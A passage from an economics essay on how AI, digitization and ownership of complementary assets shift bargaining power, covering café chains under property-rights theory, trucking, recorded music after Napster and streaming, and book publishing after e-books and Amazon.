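With α at 0.2 the bar is 1.6, so coordination has to make her effort 60% more productive. With α at 0.5 the bar is 2.5. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the bar everyone invests more under central ownership, and it is sure to be better. Central ownership can also be better below the bar if headquarters' investment matters much more than the managers'.

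The theory incorporates Hayek's argument by assuming that a café is worthless without local knowledge and that managers can't hand this knowledge over. Economists call such knowledge inalienable. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café doesn't help it, because that café is useless without the other manager. Headquarters' ownership therefore gives it no extra reason to invest and gives the managers less reason to. The managers should own the cafés, however large the gains from coordination might have been.

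AI could make the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that read old records, learn experts' habits from transcripts and eye-tracking, and find patterns that no person could, for example in fraud. Hayek's examples of local knowledge included half-empty cargo ships and surplus stock, but a large retailer's computers can now track its stock and delivery trucks from far away. Once knowledge can move to headquarters along with ownership of the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

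Headquarters must also be able to use what it collects. If there are N cafés and headquarters can process information from only K of them, the bar for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold is about 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. In the café business, a gain of a quarter from coordination is plausible, but a sixfold gain is hard to imagine. This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary.

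These figures compare two extremes, in which headquarters owns either all ten cafés or none. A chain that can handle only two cafés would be unlikely to buy all ten. It could own two and let independent managers run the other eight under its brand. The slides for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hitzig and Brynjolfsson, 2025) describe a more gradual change, in which more knowledge moves to the center as K rises. This seems more realistic, and it means ownership could shift gradually over years.

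### What happens to the person who knew

An arrangement can raise total output and still leave one side with no profit. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) shows this with the example of a wholesaler and a local retailer. At first only the retailer knows what her customers want, so the wholesaler needs her and they split the revenue equally. Then sensors and prediction software give the wholesaler the same knowledge. He no longer has to bargain and can pay her just enough to cover the cost of her effort.

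The combined gain, after subtracting the cost of both sides' effort, rises by a third. The wholesaler's share of it nearly triples, and the retailer's falls to zero. The retailer works twice as hard for the same income, so her income alone would not show that she is worse off.

Employers already collect some of the data needed for this kind of transfer. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) describes a system that Amazon has used to track the productivity of its warehouse workers, and that could dismiss them automatically. According to the paper, monitoring extends to office jobs, where software can track what people do online. Tracking output is different from learning how someone works, but a detailed enough record could be used for both.

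An experienced claims adjuster, for example, can tell from a few odd details that a claim deserves a second look. As long as only she can do this, she can ask for a raise or take the skill to a competitor. Once an agent has learned it from recordings of her work, she can still take the skill elsewhere, but her employer no longer needs her to stay. She could have asked for payment before the recording started, but afterwards she has nothing to withhold. This is the same hold-up problem the power plant faced, except that here the employee is the one who invested too early.

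Foreseeing this, she may keep her best tricks to herself or not bother to develop new ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization may weaken people's incentives to build skills, but in their formal model, knowledge becomes transferable and nobody resists handing it over. A company that copies its experts' knowledge once may get a great deal of it cheaply but little new knowledge afterward, unless the AI can learn by itself.

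The law could change this bargain. Beraja and Yuchtman argue that AI gives value to resources whose ownership is unsettled, such as online content. Records of how employees do their jobs are arguably another example. If neither the law nor the employment contract covers these records, the company that stores them will in practice decide how to use them.

### Could the managers do without headquarters?

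Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that managers can't team up without headquarters. They favor a central hub because, like the shared standard that Klein and Wieczorek describe, it needs far fewer connections than direct links between all the managers. A hub can also punish a manager who breaks an agreement by cutting her off from the whole network, while another manager can withhold only her own café.

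But easy contracting between agents might remove much of this advantage. If each café's agent can share stock, swap staff and order jointly with the others, two managers may be able to coordinate to some extent on their own. Suppose they get the same gain λ on what each could do alone. Counting through the six orders again then gives a bar for central ownership of (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). With α at 0.2, the bar rises only from 1.6 to 1.75, but with α at 0.5 it rises from 2.5 to 4. So the right to team up is worth little to managers who depend heavily on headquarters, but a lot to those who could nearly do without it.

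*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published reply to the chapter, suggests that AI could make managers much more independent. In a franchise, he points out, headquarters knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains that is hard to describe, while many local routines are already in the manual. If AI can copy a manager's knowledge, it can copy headquarters' knowledge too. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and plan her stock as well as a large chain does. This would raise α in the model, and an increase from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the bar from 1.6 to 2.8.

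Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they expect central ownership to keep its advantage where the cafés depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb answers that networks of small firms can also coordinate. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace and on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, use sophisticated tools for payments and logistics while making their own business decisions. He also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge.

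Goldfarb's third point is that AI may spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, if AI developers compete and regulation allows open models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why AI should stay in a few hands.

Goldfarb is persuasive about knowledge, but much of what a franchisee gets from headquarters isn't knowledge. AI can teach a café owner to buy beans as well as a chain does, but it can't give her the right to use the chain's name or the discount for ordering for a thousand cafés. An online seller may likewise make all her own decisions and still depend on a marketplace that can raise its fees. Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see it as an example of centralization, because one person makes decisions that once took thousands of people, while Goldfarb argues it could equally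 mean that individuals can now compete with large corporations. Which of them is right depends on how many such companies there are and whether they can reach customers without someone else's permission.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that could keep decisions local. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how to read a face or handle a case too rare to appear in the data. Distance matters even when machines make all the decisions, since a rover on Mars has to steer around a rock before instructions from Earth can arrive. Contracts between machines will have gaps too, so an agent on the spot may need authority to handle unexpected events. Competition law can also block mergers, licensing rules can require a human pilot or physician, and people may want a human judge.

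They expect the technical limits to shrink as AI improves. In their slides, they say the objection about unrecordable knowledge contradicts the premise of the workshop, which was about transformative AI. That is a fair defense of the model, but it makes the model a poor guide to next year. The legal limits could remain however good the technology becomes, because a government can keep them in place.

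### Cookies, supermarkets and trucks

Companies began to move local decisions to headquarters long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system and used it to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, its co-founder Debbi Fields described the store manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan." The company could reduce its managers' independence without anything like modern AI because selling cookies is fairly repetitive.

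Walmart did the same for a far larger range of goods. From 1987 it connected its stores to headquarters by satellite, so managers there could see each product's sales. By 1991 its computers were generating orders for individual stores and sharing sales data with suppliers. Central managers, rather than store managers, chose what each store stocked and bargained with manufacturers.

That system also affected independent shopkeepers outside it. In 1985, Walmart's first full year in Independence, Iowa, its store sold $10 million worth of goods, while the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Most of Walmart's sales must have come from other local shops, and Brynjolfsson and Benzell report that a dozen businesses closed over the next four years. The shopkeepers' knowledge lost its value when their customers left, without anyone having to buy the shops or copy what the owners knew.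 Walmart also had low prices and enormous buying power, so we can't tell from this case how much of its success came from central information.

Trucking offers a cleaner test, because researchers could compare trucks with and without on-board computers, which let a company see how its drivers drive. A driver who owns his truck pays for the wear, so he has a reason to treat it gently. A company driver has less reason to, unless his employer can monitor him. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) found that driver ownership was more common on long hauls than on short ones, and that it declined with the adoption of on-board computers, particularly on longer hauls. Companies had less need to let drivers own their trucks once they could check directly how carefully the trucks were driven.

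The computers made agreements about driving easier to write and enforce, and ownership of trucks shifted from drivers to companies. This suggests that easier contracting does not always favor small, independent businesses. Agents that can check work in detail could similarly shift ownership of equipment from freelancers to companies.

But on-board computers also led firms to contract out work. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* examines whether companies with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a carrier between 1987 and 1997. Features that improved drivers' incentives led companies to use their own trucks, but features that improved the use of trucks led them to hire carriers. This is presumably because a carrier with many customers has a better chance of finding a load for the return trip. An AI agent that both supervises drivers and finds loads could have both effects,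 and the net effect would depend on which job had been the bigger problem.

### Compute, distribution and data

The property-rights theory suggests looking at who owns complementary assets, meaning things that a product or skill must be combined with to make money. For an AI agent, three of the most important are compute, distribution and data. The owner of any of these can shut others out, and this gives the owner more power the harder it is for those shut out to find a replacement.

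**Compute** means the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Its owner can shut out AI developers who rent computing power from it and any business whose agents run on it. The owner may have almost no power over a small company that uses little compute, because that company can usually switch to another provider or rent machines to run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. The owner can have a great deal of power over a developer that needs a whole data center, since the developer has fewer alternatives and may have to wait for someone to build one.

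**Distribution** means access to customers, for example through a store, an app or a list of search results. Its owner can shut out sellers, or push them so far down the page that customers don't find them. Anyone can set up a website, but it is much harder to change where customers habitually look. An owner of distribution can also start competing with its suppliers, as Netflix did when it began producing its own shows and films. Agents that check every seller would weaken this power, since shoppers' habits would matter less. But if most shoppers use the same agent, its owner can decide which sellers they see.

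**Data** includes client lists, medical records and recordings of skilled work. Its owner can stop rivals from using it to train or guide an agent. Brynjolfsson and Benzell observe that people have little bargaining power over their data if other people's data would do as well. One driver's trips are easy to replace with another's, but a hospital's records of a rare disease may not be. Unlike with a data center, anyone who has seen data may be able to keep a copy, and its owner may never be able to shut them out again. Control of data therefore relies heavily on secrecy and on laws that are still unsettled.

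A business that lacks all three assets may have to bargain with several owners at once. Suppose an agent company could spend $40 million on an improvement worth $100 million, but only with access to one particular data center and one particular online store. If the three owners split the gain equally, the company gets about $33 million and doesn't invest. If many data centers compete for its business, it has to share only with the store and gets about $50 million, so it invests. Hart and Moore conclude that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner, and the company might try to buy the store. But the people who built the store would then have less reason to improve it.

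## Recorded music after file sharing and streaming

For most of the twentieth century, a musician who wanted a large audience needed a record label. The label chose which artists to record, paid for the studio, pressed the records, shipped them to shops and persuaded radio stations to play them. Most artists without a label could reach only the people who came to their concerts.

Digitization made nearly all of this cheaper. In 1999 a program called Napster let people copy each other's music files over the internet for free, usually without the rights holders' permission. Apple's iTunes store began selling single songs as downloads a few years later, and streaming services such as Spotify then offered millions of songs for a monthly fee. Recording also became cheap. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) gives the example of GarageBand,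 software that does the work of a recording studio and runs on an iPhone. A musician can now make a song in a bedroom and pay a distributor such as DistroKid a small fee to deliver it to the streaming services.

Listeners' attention stayed scarce because people still had the same number of hours in the day. Famous old recordings also stayed scarce, since a service that lacks the Beatles' recordings can't commission a substitute. Promotion became more valuable because far more songs now compete for the same hours.

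### Revenue since Napster

Record labels lost much of their income to file sharing before streaming restored it. These figures come from the industry's trade bodies, IFPI for the world and RIAA for the United States.

| Market | 1999 | Low point | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | about $22 billion | $13.1 billion (2014) | $31.7 billion (2025) |
| United States, at retail prices | $14.6 billion | about $6.9 billion (2015) | $17.7 billion (2024) |

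The earlier world figures are from the World Economic Forum (2023), and the latest is from Music Business Worldwide's *As recorded music revenues hit $31.7B globally* (2026). The comparison is approximate because IFPI recalculates past years at current exchange rates (Music Business Worldwide, *Global recorded music industry*). In the United States, growth resumed in 2016, when revenue rose 11.4% to $7.7 billion (Ingram, 2017). The 2024 figure is from RIAA's *100 Million Paid Subscriptions Milestone Drives US Recorded Music* (2025).

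The recent record revenues are not adjusted for inflation. *U.S. Recorded Music Revenue Up 8% in 2023* (2024) puts the American total for 1999 at $26.9 billion in recent prices, compared with $17.1 billion in 2023. The same adjustment would raise the world total for 1999 from $22 billion to about $40 billion. The industry has recovered from its collapse, but after inflation it is still smaller than at the height of the CD.

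### Why letting in more songs produces more hits

The major labels warned that falling revenue would weaken the incentive to invest in new music, but the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, according to *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018). The American economist Joel Waldfogel calls the growth of new work in music and other creative industries a digital renaissance. According to *Digitization and the Quality and Quantity of New Music, Books, and Movies* (Waldfogel, 2015), piracy reduced what a song could earn, but lower production, distribution and promotion costs made releasing one cheaper.

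Waldfogel argues that the extra songs aren't all bad, on the grounds that no one can predict success well. Only about one new film in ten makes money, and the rates for books and music are similar. The screenwriter William Goldman said of Hollywood that "nobody knows anything," and Waldfogel makes a milder version of that claim about songs.

Suppose musicians have nine songs ready, which would sell 100, 50, 20, 10, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 thousand copies. Recording is expensive, so labels release only three. If they could predict sales perfectly, they would choose the top three, which would sell 170,000 copies. If recording then became cheap, the other six songs would add only 30,000 sales. But if the labels had guessed, and chosen the songs that sell 50, 10 and 4 thousand copies, the other six would add 136,000 sales, including 100,000 from the most popular song.

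Economists already called the smaller gain the "long tail", after the mass of obscure products that an online store can stock because it has no shelves to fill. Aguiar and Waldfogel call the larger gain the "random long tail", because the extra products may turn out to be anything from flops to hits.

To measure it, Aguiar and Waldfogel used sales of almost four million digital tracks by about 75,000 artists in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries. They estimated how far songs compete with one another, which the nine-song example ignores, and then calculated what Americans would lose if only a third of recent releases existed. They did this once keeping the songs that actually sold best, and once keeping the songs that would have been predicted to sell best from facts such as the artist's past sales, genre and label.

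After subtracting what listeners paid, the extra songs were worth nearly 20 times as much to them in the second version as in the first. When revenue and the cost of making the songs are also counted, the gain was still more than 10 times as large. These ratios do not mean that listeners became 20 times better off. The data covered only digital singles and did not include each song's price, so any dollar estimate is rough, though the price does not affect the ratio.

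The ratio depends heavily on how well labels can predict sales. A talent scout who has heard the song and seen the band play has information that a statistical forecast lacks. If scouts predict sales much better than the forecast does, the true ratio is lower. Aguiar and Waldfogel tested different degrees of predictability and still concluded that the random long tail was substantially larger than the ordinary one. Waldfogel later found the same for books, films and television.

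The argument also requires listeners to find the good songs among the new ones. They seem to have done so, because independent labels and new artists account for growing shares of best-selling new music. Waldfogel has also measured the quality of each year's music, using critics' retrospective lists of the best songs and albums, and how much people still buy and broadcast that year's music, adjusted for its age. The critics' lists showed no sign of a decline after Napster, while sales and airplay suggested an improvement. Waldfogel's *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* concludes that the best new products became substantially better. Critics and buyers have different tastes, so their agreement that music did not get worse is more convincing than either measure alone.

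### The labels' catalogs

A streaming service can hardly do without the famous songs, though it doesn't need most new ones. Three companies known as the majors, Universal, Sony and Warner, own or distribute a large share of the famous songs. In the United States, Universal and Sony alone have about two thirds of the market, including some music that they only distribute. The majors' catalogs are complementary assets of the kind the property-rights theory describes. A service that loses Universal's songs can't make up for them by playing more of Sony's, so each major can threaten to withdraw songs that subscribers would miss.

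Labels keep most of their licensing terms secret. One exception is a 2011 contract between Sony and Spotify that The Verge published in 2015. Spotify agreed to pay Sony up to $42.5 million in advances over three years. Sony was also entitled to a portion of 60% of Spotify's revenue, based on its share of streams, and could demand an adjustment if another label got better terms. The contract dates from the months before Spotify opened in the United States, when the major labels had far more bargaining power than Spotify.

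The majors also acquired shares in Spotify, so they stood to gain even if the service later became powerful. In 2018 Sony sold half of its 5.7% stake for $768 million and Warner sold its entire stake for $504 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026). Universal still held 3.1% of Spotify, worth €3.2 billion, at the end of 2025, and has since begun to sell half of that stake.

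How much of this money reached musicians depended on what they could negotiate. Labels usually pay an artist an advance and keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered it. Warner credited a quarter of its proceeds to artists' accounts but counted the money toward unrecovered advances, so an artist who still owed a lot might have received no cash. Sony and Universal agreed to pay artists regardless of what they owed. Taylor Swift had made this a condition of signing with Universal in 2018. Music Business Worldwide estimates that Universal's artists could receive about $131 million from the $467 million of shares it sold in the first half of 2026.

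### The power of a playlist

In return, the labels want Spotify's influence over what people hear next. Many Spotify users listen to playlists that its staff or software put together. A playlist's effect is hard to measure because editors choose songs that are already becoming popular.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimated how Spotify playlists affect a song's streams. They followed songs as they joined and left large playlists, compared songs just inside an automated top 50 with songs just outside it, and studied songs that appeared on the New Music Friday list in some countries but not others. All three methods pointed to large effects. A place on Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, added almost 20 million streams, worth $116,000 to $163,000. Hits Daily Double, a music trade publication, reports that this range assumes payments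 of $6 to $8.40 per thousand streams, and that a place on the playlist RapCaviar was worth $60,000 to $84,000.

The performer may receive only a small part of this. Contracts from the record and CD era often gave the label 80% and the artist 20%, and Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* notes that some of these splits have carried over into streaming. On such a contract, a place on Today's Top Hits would earn the artist about $23,000 to $33,000. The roundup also notes that the United States outlawed secret payments for radio play long ago, but similar rules have had little effect on streaming.

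Playlists can also shift power between companies. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen found in *Platform Power Struggle* that the independent labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Compared with playlists run by the majors, Spotify's own playlists favored new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified. This may be only because Spotify was testing more unknown artists. But each stream that moves from a major to an independent label makes Spotify need the major slightly less when its license comes up for renewal, and the majors' share of Spotify's royalties fell over the same period.

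### Labels, services and self-releasing artists

The majors and Merlin, an agency that negotiates for independent labels, together accounted for 87% of streams on Spotify in 2017 and 71% in 2024. In 2025 their share rose to 72%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2026). This share is an awkward measure of concentration because it counts many independent labels alongside the majors, and because part of the decline came from companies that began to license their music to Spotify directly. It still suggests that a sizable share of listening moved to companies outside the old system, and that this shift has stalled. The ten most-streamed songs of 2025 all came from the majors.

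Self-releasing artists are by far the most numerous group. In 2024, 8.2 million of them earned $2.0 billion in revenue, according to MIDiA Research's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Reach $36.2 Billion in 2024 Amid Slower Growth*. That was between 5% and 6% of the market, or about $244 per artist. Their revenue grew 4.7% that year while their number grew more than 16%, so average revenue per artist must have fallen by about a tenth.

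Streams are similarly uneven across songs. Dynamoi's *Majors Supply Just 3.8% of New Music in 2025 Streaming Glut* (2026) reports data from the research firm Luminate showing that about 120 million of the 253 million tracks available in 2025 had almost no streams. The majors supplied under 4% of new tracks, so they don't owe their position to the number of songs they release.

Most services pool their subscription money and divide it roughly according to streams, which sends most of it to the most popular songs. Newer rules favor popular songs even more. Spotify, for example, no longer pays for recordings with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year. The amount is tiny for any one song but adds up across millions of songs. MIDiA Research's *Music Market Shares* found that self-releasing artists' streams grew faster than their revenue in 2025, which it attributes to rules that favor larger artists.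 Independent labels that use a major for distribution also increased their streaming revenue faster than those that don't, so an independent label's success can also strengthen a major.

It is harder to tell how profit has moved between labels and services. In the first half of 2022, streaming services added only a third as much revenue as the music companies that supply them. In the first half of 2025, they added more than twice as much, according to MIDiA Research's *Global recorded music revenues up 5.9% in H1 2025*. These figures are for revenue, not profit, but Spotify is now clearly profitable after losing money for much of its history. MMR Magazine's *Universal Music Group Cashes In on Spotify Stake* (2026) reports an operating profit of $762 million in one quarter of 2026.

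Music therefore only partly resembles the candle market. Making and delivering a song became cheap, and millions of people started doing it, but two groups instead of one control what stayed scarce. The major labels own the famous recordings, and the streaming services control much of the promotion. Each can hurt the other by withholding what it has, so they have to share the profit. Self-releasing artists have nothing comparable to withhold, so they have to accept whatever payment rules the labels and streaming services agree on.

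### Listeners gained more than musicians

The case for a digital renaissance is almost entirely about listeners. They have far more music to choose from and, after inflation, pay less for it in total than they did in 1999. For musicians, this means less money spread across many more songs.

Waldfogel found in American labor data that the total earnings of creative workers were rising while the average was falling. A falling average doesn't prove that established artists lost income. Suppose ten musicians earn $30,000 each, and ten hobbyists start selling songs and make $4,000 each. Total earnings rise from $300,000 to $340,000 and the average drops from $30,000 to $17,000, although nobody earns less than before. Waldfogel says it is unclear how much of the decline comes from new, low-earning entrants like these. The $244 average for self-releasing artists doesn't prove a loss of income either,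 because many of them have other jobs and would have earned nothing from music in 1995.

Artists signed to major labels may even be getting a larger share of the labels' revenue. According to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), their share rose from 31.0% in 2016 to 35.5% in 2024. IFPI represents the labels and has an interest in presenting them as generous, and the figure leaves out distribution deals. But bargaining theory would also predict an increase, because an artist who could release a song without the label can ask for more than one who couldn't.

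Labels still spend heavily to give artists a reason to sign with them. According to IFPI, they invested $8.1 billion in marketing and in finding and developing artists in 2024, more than a quarter of the industry's global revenue that year. This money buys attention, which cheap recording software does not make any less expensive.

The objection is therefore right about who gained most, but that doesn't mean cheap entry made musicians as a group worse off. Piracy reduced the money available, and would have even if recording had stayed expensive. Cheap entry spread the remaining money over more people, some of whom had never had a chance before. Musicians in the middle, who once had a label contract and a modest living, probably have the best reason to complain. Neither average earnings nor superstar earnings show how they fared.

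### AI-generated songs and licensed AI

AI has reduced the cost of making a song to almost nothing. The French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put the figure at almost 75,000 in April. At the October rate, Deezer receives as many AI-generated tracks in about eleven days as Spotify added songs in all of 2017, which was nearly a million.

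People rarely listen to AI-generated tracks. These tracks make up 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, which typically means that software rather than a person played the song. If the proportion is still that high, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks are less than half a percent of all streams on Deezer.

The fraud works because royalties for all streams come from a shared pool. If a pool of $1 million pays for 200 million streams, each stream earns half a cent. Someone who adds 10 million fake streams across thousands of AI-generated tracks collects about $48,000, all of it from other people's royalties. Spreading the streams makes the fraud harder to notice than if one unknown song had 10 million plays. Deezer says it withholds payment when it detects such streams.

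If the random-long-tail argument is right, a large number of new songs should include some hits. Few have appeared on Deezer, partly because people who upload tracks to commit fraud don't need to make them good. Listeners are also unlikely to come across the tracks that Deezer detects as AI-generated, because it keeps them out of its recommendations. It excluded 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, and will soon let users remove them from search results too. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of people could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one in a blind test, so the low share of streams is weak evidence that listeners would dislike the music if they heard it. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to emphasize the problem.

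The major labels first responded to AI music companies by suing Suno and Udio in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Both companies' software turns a written description into a finished song. The labels then began to offer licenses. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Universal and Udio announced a new subscription service that would train on licensed music and keep users' creations inside the service. Warner's agreement with Suno was looser, letting paying users download songs up to a monthly limit. Artists could decide whether AI-generated songs used their names and voices. The companies did not disclose the prices.

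The limits on downloading matter as much as the fees. A song that can't be downloaded from Udio can't compete for royalties on Spotify or Deezer, so Universal can earn money from AI-generated music while keeping it out of the royalty pool that pays its own artists. Musicians who release their own work also face large numbers of AI-generated songs, but they have no catalog large enough to bargain with.

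## Book publishing after e-books and self-publishing

Before e-books, most authors needed a publisher as much as most musicians needed a record label. The publisher paid an advance against royalties, often five figures. It edited the manuscript, printed the book, promoted it to critics and shipped copies to bookshops. It usually paid to ship unsold copies back, so it bore most of the loss on a book that failed.

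Amazon made parts of book publishing cheap. Its Kindle e-reader, which went on sale in November 2007, removed the need to print and ship copies. Its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, let authors sell e-books without a publisher. The main study of what followed is *Storming the gatekeepers* (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2015). An earlier version (Waldfogel and Reimers, 2012) gives 2010 figures for where a reader's money went when a publisher sold the book.

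| | Hardcover at $26 | E-book at $9.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Store | $13.00 | $3.00 |
| Author | $3.90 | $2.25 |
| Printing, storage and shipping | $3.25 | none |
| Editing, design and typesetting | $0.80 | $0.38 |
| Marketing | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| Left for the publisher | $4.05 | $3.76 |

The publisher kept almost as much from the cheaper e-book as from the print book, while the author received much less than from print. Editing and marketing didn't really become cheap, because they are mostly fixed costs that the publisher spreads over the copies it sells.

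Authors who published through Amazon received 70% of the price, minus a delivery fee. An author could sell her own e-book for $4.99 and keep about $3.50, compared with $2.25 from a $9.99 e-book sold by a publisher. But she got no advance, had to pay for her own editor and cover, and bookshops rarely stocked her book.

### Bestsellers that began without a publisher

In 2012 the crime novelist Sue Grafton called self-publishing a short cut and compared it to learning five easy piano pieces and then expecting to play Carnegie Hall, but readers were already less dismissive of it than she was.

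Waldfogel and Reimers had no sales figures for most e-books, so they estimated sales from *USA Today*'s weekly list of the 150 bestselling books, which combined print and e-book sales and included self-published titles. For some of these books, they had actual sales figures from the research firm Nielsen or the trade magazine Publishers Weekly. Sales fell with rank in a regular way, so they could roughly estimate the missing figures from a book's rank. They then checked which books had started out self-published.

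Such books first appeared on the list in 2011. By 2013 they made up a tenth of both listings and estimated sales, and almost a third in romance. Publishers find it as hard as record labels do to predict what will sell. They had evidently been rejecting, or never seeing, books that many people wanted. Readers also gained an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion a year from lower prices.

These figures classify books by how they were first published, and many successful authors later moved to a publisher. In the 2012 estimates, E. L. James's *Fifty Shades* trilogy accounts for about three quarters of sales of originally self-published bestsellers, and most of those copies were sold after Random House began publishing it. So the study is good evidence that publishers missed popular books, but weaker evidence that popular authors could do without publishers.

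Authors who never self-published may have gained too, because they could now threaten to self-publish. In *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, Peukert and Reimers (2018) studied more than 90,000 deals between authors and publishers from 2002 to 2015, comparing different kinds of books as self-publishing spread. Authors' terms improved, as bargaining theory predicts. Advances also became better predictors of a book's later sales.

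Self-publishing has since grown from about 61,000 books in 2006 to 236,000 in 2011, according to Bowker, which issues book identification numbers (ISBNs) in the United States. The total first passed a million in 2017, according to Bowker (2018). In 2025 it reached 3.5 million, compared with 642,000 from traditional publishers, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). These counts are rough because a book published in hardcover, paperback and e-book needs three ISBNs, while a Kindle e-book needs none, as Publishers Weekly noted in its report on the 2016 figures.

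Sales are far less evenly spread than titles. In 2021, the five largest publishers, known as the Big Five, still had nearly 60% of the American market for trade books (books for general readers), according to *United States v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA*, a website about the merger trial described below.

### The fight over e-book prices

Self-publishing made authors less dependent on publishers, but both came to depend more on Amazon. Amazon had about 30% of American book retailing in mid-2012. It doesn't publish its current share, but common industry estimates put it at around half of print sales and well over half of e-book sales.

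In the Kindle's early years, publishers sold e-books to Amazon at a wholesale price and Amazon set the retail price. It sold many bestsellers for $9.99, often at a loss. Publishers feared that readers would come to expect that price and that Amazon would eventually insist on paying less. Apple, which was about to open an e-book store for the iPad, offered them a contract that let them set the retail price and gave Apple 30% of it. Apple could also match any lower price elsewhere, which gave publishers a strong reason to impose the same arrangement on Amazon. They did, and Judge Denise Cote (2013) found that many e-book prices rose significantly in April 2010.

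Publishers were willing to give up money for this control. Suppose Amazon had been paying a publisher $13 for an e-book and selling it for $9.99. If the publisher set the price at $12.99 and the store kept 30%, the publisher would receive $9.09 a copy, almost $4 less than before.

The US Justice Department and 33 states and territories sued Apple and five publishers, and the publishers settled. After a trial, Judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had conspired with them to raise prices. Apple eventually paid $450 million, most of it to people who had bought e-books. The case left each publisher to negotiate with Amazon alone, because competition law forbids rivals to agree on prices even when they are dealing with a much stronger buyer.

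In 2014 Hachette, one of the five big publishers, was negotiating a new e-book contract with Amazon. Amazon controlled publishers' access to its customers. During the talks it stopped taking advance orders for many Hachette books, including a new crime novel by J. K. Rowling, and let deliveries of others run weeks late. Hachette had bargaining power too, because Amazon couldn't get those books from anyone else.

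This was hold-up, though a milder case than the power plant beside a coal mine, because other shops still sold the books. Hachette had already paid its authors' advances and planned publicity for particular dates. A new book often makes many of its sales in the first few weeks, so a delay could waste much of that investment. Hachette's authors lost sales for months over a contract they had no part in negotiating. In November 2014 the two companies agreed that Hachette would set its own e-book prices and get better terms if it kept them low.

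The survival of print helped publishers resist Amazon, because they can sell a paperback through thousands of other shops, whereas Kindle owners buy most of their e-books from Amazon. E-book sales of American trade titles grew from $69 million in 2008 to $1.5 billion in 2012 but then leveled off, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Publishing Ecosystem in the Digital Era*. They were about a quarter of trade book sales at the end of 2013, by the economist Richard Gilbert's figures, cited in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

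### The merger that a court blocked

Publishers also tried to match Amazon's size by merging. When Penguin and Random House announced in October 2012 that they would merge, *The New York Times* reported that the merger would help them deal with the power of internet retailers. The merged company, Penguin Random House, later agreed to buy another of the largest publishers, Simon & Schuster, for about $2.2 billion.

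The US government objected that this deal would hurt authors. The publishers control the large advances that authors compete for when their books are likely bestsellers, and an author does best when several publishers want the same book. Suppose a manuscript is worth $600,000, $550,000 and $400,000 to three publishers. In an auction, the first has to pay slightly more than $550,000. If the first two merge, the combined company has to pay only slightly more than $400,000.

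In October 2022 the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2022) blocked Penguin Random House's merger with Simon & Schuster because it might substantially reduce competition for the US rights to books that publishers expect to sell best. The Bookseller reported that the combined company would have had 49% of that market, more than twice its closest competitor's share. In 2023 the investment firm KKR bought Simon & Schuster for $1.62 billion. KKR owned no rival publisher, so Simon & Schuster remained a separate bidder for authors' books.

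The ruling mainly protected a small group of successful authors. Authors Alliance, a group that represents authors, points out in *Opinion Released in U.S. v. Bertelsmann* (2022) that these authors' books received 70% of all advances but made up only 2% of commercial publishers' titles. It criticized the court for paying too little attention to how differently publishing works for everyone else. An author with only one offer couldn't have started an auction with or without the merger.

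The Apple and Penguin Random House cases limited publishers' ability to combine against Amazon, through agreements in the first case and mergers in the second. Each had a good justification, since higher e-book prices hurt readers and fewer bidders hurt authors. But neither addressed the size of Amazon's store, which worried publishers.

### One main store or several services

In books, as in music, copies became cheap to make and deliver, but attention stayed scarce. Control over access to that attention is more concentrated in books, because Amazon dominates online bookselling while several streaming services compete for listeners.

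Suppose a book publisher earns half its revenue through one store, and a record label earns a quarter of its revenue through each of four services. If the store drops the publisher, or one of the services drops the label, and a third of the affected customers go elsewhere for the books or songs, the publisher loses a third of its revenue and the label loses a sixth. So the publisher has more to lose from a dispute, even if its books are as popular as the label's songs.

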